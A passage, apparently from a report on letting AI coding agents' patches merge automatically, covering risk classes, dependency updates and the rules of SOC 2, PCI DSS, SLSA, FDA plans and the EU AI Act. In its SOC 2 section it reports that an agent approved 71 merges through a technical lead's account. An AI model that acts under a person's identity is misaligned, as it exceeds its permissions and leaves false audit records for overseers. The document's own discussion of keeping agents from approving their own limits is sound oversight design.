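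Meta has enough changes to detect small differences, but it didn't assign them at random either. It once relaxed RADAR's limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't reduce safety, but they give only overall revert and incident rates. Without separate rates for before and after Meta relaxed the limit, a small rise in harm could go unnoticed.

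### When to restore approval

A good record supports automatic merging only as long as the conditions that produced it hold. Papadakis, who applied Deming's rule to several manufacturing processes, notes that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and that no parts come from a process that has gone out of control. In several of the examples, the process didn't improve enough over a long period for the factory to stop inspecting every part. Some classes of software change may likewise need approval indefinitely.

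A team should set the threshold for restoring approval separately for each class, so that good results in one class can't hide a problem in another. Suppose 200 changes in a class merge automatically each month, and engineers usually revert 0.4% of them. If the team restores approval after three or more reverts in a month, it will do so by chance about once every 21 months. If the revert rate rises to 2%, the team has a 76% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month.

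Some events, such as a serious incident in a class the team considered harmless, should restore human approval without waiting for a count. Such an incident shows that the class contains changes that don't belong there. Baudin gives similar advice about a supplier with only three defects in a million parts. A new defect is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, so the factory should inspect every part until it is confident again.

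Changes to the system can also make its record outdated. If the company replaces the model that writes patches, the new one may make fewer mistakes overall but more that the existing tests miss. A new classifier may draw the line between classes differently. The code can change too, as when a site that only displayed information starts taking payments. In each case, the team can return to silent classification, test the system on past changes and resume automatic merging once the results are good enough.

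It also helps to decide in advance what will end a period of restored approval. The two-reviewer rule reported at Amazon, which an internal document quoted by NDTV called "controlled friction", was due to last 90 days. A fixed end date keeps a temporary rule from becoming permanent, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone. A target such as 300 audited changes with no serious fault would be better. Kilian and Ingram call Google's own review of CodeMender's patches temporary, but don't say what results would end it.

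### Automatic dependency updates

Many teams already let software merge one kind of change without approval, namely updates to the libraries their programs depend on. Tools such as Dependabot and Renovate open a pull request when a library has a new version, and some teams merge these automatically if the tests pass. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found automatic tools merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests.

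Risk classes usually come from version numbers. A move from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 should only fix bugs, a move to 2.5.0 should add features without breaking existing uses, and a move to 3.0.0, called a major update, may break them. Renovate's documentation includes an example rule that automatically merges everything except major updates.

Authors choose these numbers themselves and sometimes misjudge what will break. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) examined Java projects and found that 11.58% of updates to their outdated libraries broke something in the project. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) reports a similar figure, 11.7%, for 384 JavaScript packages. It also gives a figure of 2.30% for updates that made a project's tests fail.

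The 2.30% figure may be low partly because tests miss many problems in libraries. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) studied 521 well-tested Java projects. The projects' tests ran only 58% of direct calls to libraries and 20% of indirect calls, in which one library uses another. They then created more than a million artificial updates, each with a simple planted fault. On average, tests detected 47% of the faults in directly used libraries and 35% of those in indirectly used ones. The faults were all in functions that the tests ran, so tests would probably catch a smaller share across all the functions a project uses.

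If tests catch about half of the updates that break something, they miss about one breaking update for every one they catch. Hejderup and Gousios also tried a tool that traces which parts of a program a library's changes could affect. It detected 74% of the direct faults and 64% of the indirect ones, but flagged some harmless updates. Some update tools show a confidence score based on how much of the changed library code the tests cover. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) warns that these scores may mislead when the tests are shallow.

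Tests are even less likely to detect a deliberate attack. On 31 March 2026, attackers used a stolen account to publish versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, that installed software for controlling the victim's computer remotely. A project that merged the update immediately could have installed the malicious version before anyone reported the attack.

Waiting a few days reduces this risk, even if nobody on the team reads the update. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites an analysis of ten such attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. Dependabot now waits three days by default. Seven days was the most common choice among the early users Tanaka and colleagues studied. Updates that fix known security faults skip Dependabot's waiting period.

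This protection depends on other people examining the new version during the wait. Outsiders don't examine a company's own patch, so leaving it in a queue for three days adds no protection unless somebody reads or tests it.

Some organisations have written rules for these updates. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023), a proposal at a British public body, would have minor updates merged automatically after three days, but only in parts of the code with adequate test coverage. Major updates would need approval. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* tells teams to choose a level of automatic merging based on how confident they are in their pipeline. Since 10 August 2026, the default has included updates that add features. The university's system approves these merges only during weekday working hours, so that someone is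 more likely to be available to undo a bad one.

### Approval rules for common classes of change

These rules assume that the team can roll back code and has limited what its agents can access. Legal duties may require more.

| Class of change | Evidence needed | Defensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and visual styling | An audit showing that the classifier rarely puts anything else in this class | Merge automatically and audit a random sample |
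| Mechanical edits by a fixed program | A review of the program and of its results on varied code | Approve the program once, then merge its edits automatically |
| New tests | Repeated runs, and a check of the expected results against the requirement | Merge automatically, but require approval to edit or delete existing tests |
| Minor library updates | Tests that check how the program uses the library, and a wait of several days | Merge automatically in working hours |
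| Major library updates | The same, plus a review of what the new version changes | Require approval |
| Repairs to ordinary bugs | Held-out tests, a measured error rate for this agent and code, and a canary release | Require approval until the expected saving from review is clearly below its cost |
| Security repairs | Attack inputs the agent hasn't seen, and a comparison of normal behaviour before and after | Require fast approval from someone who knows the code; during an attack, switch off the vulnerable feature if possible |
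| Payments, permissions and changes that could destroy data | All the evidence for ordinary bugs, plus a tested way to limit or repair the harm | Require approval from someone who knows the system, even after a long clean record |
| The classifier, release rules, monitoring limits and agents' permissions | Tests with known-bad changes | Always require approval, and don't let an agent approve changes to its own limits |

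## What laws, standards and auditors require

A customer, an auditor or a regulator may require a person to approve changes even when a company has good evidence that they can merge automatically. The main rules differ in whom they bind and what counts as approval.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Must a person approve each change? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Service companies whose customers want an auditor's report | Not explicitly, but changes need approval through a controlled process |
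| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Organisations that handle payment card data | An authorised party must approve changes, possibly many at once |
| SLSA Source Level 4 | Software producers that choose to claim it | Yes, two people, except for specified automation |
| FDA change control plans | Makers of medical devices sold in the US who choose to use one | The FDA approves a range of changes in advance, but the maker must still control each one |
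| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle makers in countries that apply it | The maker must assess each update, and the authority sees only some |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, mostly from December 2027 | No, but security repairs must be prompt |

### SOC 2 and the claim that no human reader is needed

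A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. No general law requires one, but business customers often ask for one. For a "type 2" report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, for example by checking a sample of changes for records of approval.

The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Under criterion CC8.1 in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". The criterion does not mention a human reader. Its "points of focus" include a process for approving changes before implementation and another for urgent changes, but using the criteria "does not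 require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". AICPA (2022) also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter that the criteria do not require "a specific array of controls".

This supports the argument by Phamous and colleagues that compliance frameworks require a change management programme but "not specifically manual peer review". They report that Vercel kept its SOC 2 compliance while it tested automatic merging, though they don't quote an auditor.

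Accounting firms differ on whether the points of focus that the AICPA revised in October 2022 are requirements. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* presents the revisions as new requirements, including a separation of duties that prevents anyone from approving or testing their own work. AAFCPAs (2023) stresses that the criteria haven't changed and that the points of focus are only considerations. The AICPA's wording favours AAFCPAs' reading, but a company has to satisfy the auditor it hires, so it should ask that auditor before it stops requiring review.

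Separation of duties is hard to apply to agents. If one copy of a model writes patches and another approves them, the two can have separate accounts and still make the same mistakes. CC8.1 doesn't settle whether they count as separate. A company would have a better case that they do if the approving system had its own instructions and evidence, and the agent that writes patches couldn't change them.

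A company can also fail an audit because of its own promises. SOC 2 measures controls against the company's commitments to customers, including those in contracts and public statements. If the company says on its website that an engineer reviews every change, automatic merging breaks that promise, even though CC8.1 might allow it. The company should change the promise before it starts merging automatically, and may need some customers' consent.

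False records are worse than missing ones. At the startup where an agent approved 71 merges through the technical lead's account, an auditor reading the log would have thought a person had approved them. A record that names the automatic rule, its version and the test results would be more accurate and more useful.

### Card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data. The PCI Security Standards Council writes it, and card companies and banks enforce it through contracts. According to the Council's *Just Published*, version 4.0.1 became the only active version after 31 December 2024. It was still the current version during the June to July consultation described in the Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

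The standard allows manual code review, automated review or both, according to the copy on WithPCI, an unofficial reference site. If a company reviews code manually, someone other than the author must review the change and management must approve it before release, according to the site's page on requirement 6.2.3.1. A company that relies entirely on automated review does not have to meet these conditions.

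The company must still follow the separate rules on change control. Any change to a live system needs "Documented change approval by authorized parties", as quoted in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*. The company also has to record the reason for the change and its security impact, test it, and have a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires separate roles for development and live operation, so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". This is partly to prevent fraud, since two people would have to collude to hide it. Assessors check compliance by tracing recent changes back to their documentation.

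These rules don't specify whether an "authorized party" could be a program. The PCI Security Standards Council comes close to answering this in *AI Principles*, which is guidance and not a requirement. The Council argues that AI systems are unsuitable for giving management-level approvals because they cannot accept responsibility. Under its guidance, an AI system may carry out any single step, from writing code to releasing it, but the pipeline as a whole "should not be fully automated".

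The Council doesn't expect a person to read every change, however. In its example, an AI system chooses and installs patches on networked machines, and a responsible person could give anything from "a blanket-level approval through to specific approval for each individual system", depending on the risk. It is less clear that a blanket approval could cover new code that an agent writes, because the example is about installing patches. A company that wants to rely on a blanket approval should narrowly define the changes it covers and get its assessor's agreement.

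When responding to an attack, an AI system may also isolate a machine or slow network traffic before anyone approves. The Council calls these "fail-secure" actions and warns that attackers might exploit them to shut down a service. The exception is easier to justify for switching off a vulnerable feature than for releasing an emergency patch, because a patch can make the program less secure.

The claim about human readers is roughly right for both frameworks. A company may not need a person to read each patch, but under the Council's guidance it still needs a named person who authorises the arrangement and answers for what the AI does.

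### Two people under SLSA

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a voluntary specification for showing how a producer made its software. Its highest level for source code, Level 4 in *Source*, requires human approval. Each change to a protected branch must be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission", and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If anyone alters the change during review, the reviewers must approve the final version too.

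The rule requires two people to approve a pull request that an agent opens under its own identity. Only one reviewer is needed if an engineer submits the same patch, because the engineer counts as one of the two. Yet the engineer may not have read the patch any more closely than a second reviewer would have.

Level 4 is mainly meant to stop one person from slipping in a malicious change. Reviewers should at least consider security. Meeting the level is evidence that two people agreed to a change, but it doesn't show that the change works.

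Under SLSA, an organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from the two-person rule. The robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no one person can have the ability to influence its identity or code. A repair agent is a less obvious candidate because, even if a company protects the agent's code, a stranger could influence its patches through the bug reports and comments it reads.

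Level 3 suits automatic merging better. It requires an organisation to enforce its own rules through the platform that hosts the code and to keep evidence that it did. Those rules could be automated tests and a risk classifier. If somebody switches a rule off, the organisation can no longer claim an unbroken record of enforcing it and has to start a new one from a later version of the code.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

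In the United States, a maker of medical devices usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device, and again to make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker that regularly retrains an AI model might have to apply each time. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so a maker no longer needs a new application for a change that is "consistent with a predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already authorised.

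The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan can include changes that software installs automatically.

Suppose a program detects fractures in X-rays. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it finds at least 95% of fractures in a held-out set and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. The maker can release a new version without another application if it finds 96% of fractures and has a false alarm rate of 8%, but not if those figures are 97% and 12%. A version that also looks for tumours needs another application however accurate it is, because the plan doesn't mention tumours.

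Somebody who approves a class of changes in advance has to judge a description of the class and the tests that will decide whether each later change qualifies, instead of examining each change. A mistake in either can let through many bad changes. Advance approval works best for a narrow kind of change that a maker expects to repeat. It is poorly suited to an agent that repairs unknown faults, since nobody can say beforehand what its patches will do.

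The plan also replaces only the regulator's approval. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical devices. Under that standard, the manufacturer must review, verify and approve design changes before implementing them. Similarly, a patch that only returns a device to its authorised specification, or only strengthens its security, often needs no new FDA application, but the manufacturer still has to control and document it.

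UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates by manufacturers seeking type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, in places such as the European Union and Japan. The United States doesn't use type approval. An authority examines how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must then "assess, identify and record" whether it affects any type-approved system, such as the brakes. If the update changes what the authority approved, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release it without asking.

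The FDA authorises particular kinds of change, while a vehicle authority mainly certifies the manufacturer's method of sorting changes. That method has the same weakness as a company's risk classifier. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that an update doesn't affect the brakes, the authority may never examine it. Aviation's DO-178C relies on a comparable analysis of what each change affects.

Regulation 156 also requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This protects drivers from a failed installation, but not from a faulty patch that installs correctly.

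### What the EU AI Act means by human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article also generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

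The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has a listed use, such as critical infrastructure, education, employment or law enforcement (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Repairing software is not a listed use, so an agent that patches an online shop is outside Article 14.

An agent that patches hiring software is probably outside it too. The hiring software is the high-risk system, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee its recommendations but doesn't require them to approve every patch. However, a patch that substantially modifies the hiring system may require a new assessment of the system's compliance with the Act. Changes the provider planned for in the original assessment are exempt, which is another form of advance approval.

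An agent that repairs an electricity grid's running control software is a harder case. The Act covers AI intended as a safety component in supplying electricity, and a regulator could argue that this agent is one. However, according to the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count. Article 14 might therefore not apply to an agent that only closes security holes, but it could apply if the agent also repairs operating faults.

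Article 14 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

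### A legal duty to repair quickly

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", which makes delay a legal risk. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but not medical devices, vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically by default, with an easy way for users to opt out or postpone them.

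Automatic installation removes the user's decision, but the manufacturer could still have an engineer approve each patch before it is sent out. The Act also requires regular security tests and reviews, so the need for speed doesn't excuse releasing an untested patch. But a manufacturer whose repairs wait 13 weeks for a reviewer, as in the earlier example of a growing backlog, would struggle to show that it acted without delay.

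Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. This should make human approval easier, because a reviewer can focus on a small fix. According to the recitals, automatic updates are unsuitable for some industrial equipment, where an unexpected one could interrupt operations.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These deadlines apply only to reporting, but they leave manufacturers less room to delay fixing a known fault.

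### Who answers for an unreviewed change

An AI agent can't be sued or pay compensation, so responsibility falls on people and companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that an Air Canada chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. A company that releases an agent's patch probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent either, though the case wasn't about software repair.

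The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member state implements through its own law, covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable, even if it wasn't careless, when a defect injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data files. The defect can come from an update or from the lack of a security update needed to keep the product safe.

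Under these rules, a product is defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Human approval isn't required, so an unreviewed patch that works isn't a defect, but an engineer's approval is no defence if the product is defective.

The directive doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses, such as a day without orders. Whether the business can recover those depends mostly on its contracts, which often cap what a supplier owes. A cap may not hold if the supplier was grossly negligent. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage, claiming losses of about $500 million, and CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited the claim. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim, citing Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have exposed the fault. The ruling didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was negligent.

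If the patch had come from an AI agent, a court could ask similar questions about how the company tested it, limited its release and decided that nobody needed to read it. Records of those decisions would help the company show that it took reasonable care. Ignoring its own written rules would hurt its case.

The company may recover little from the agent's supplier. Suppose it pays $50,000 a year for the agent, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a faulty patch leaves the company owing its customers $2 million, it must bear at least $1.95 million of that, unless it has insurance or the cap doesn't apply.
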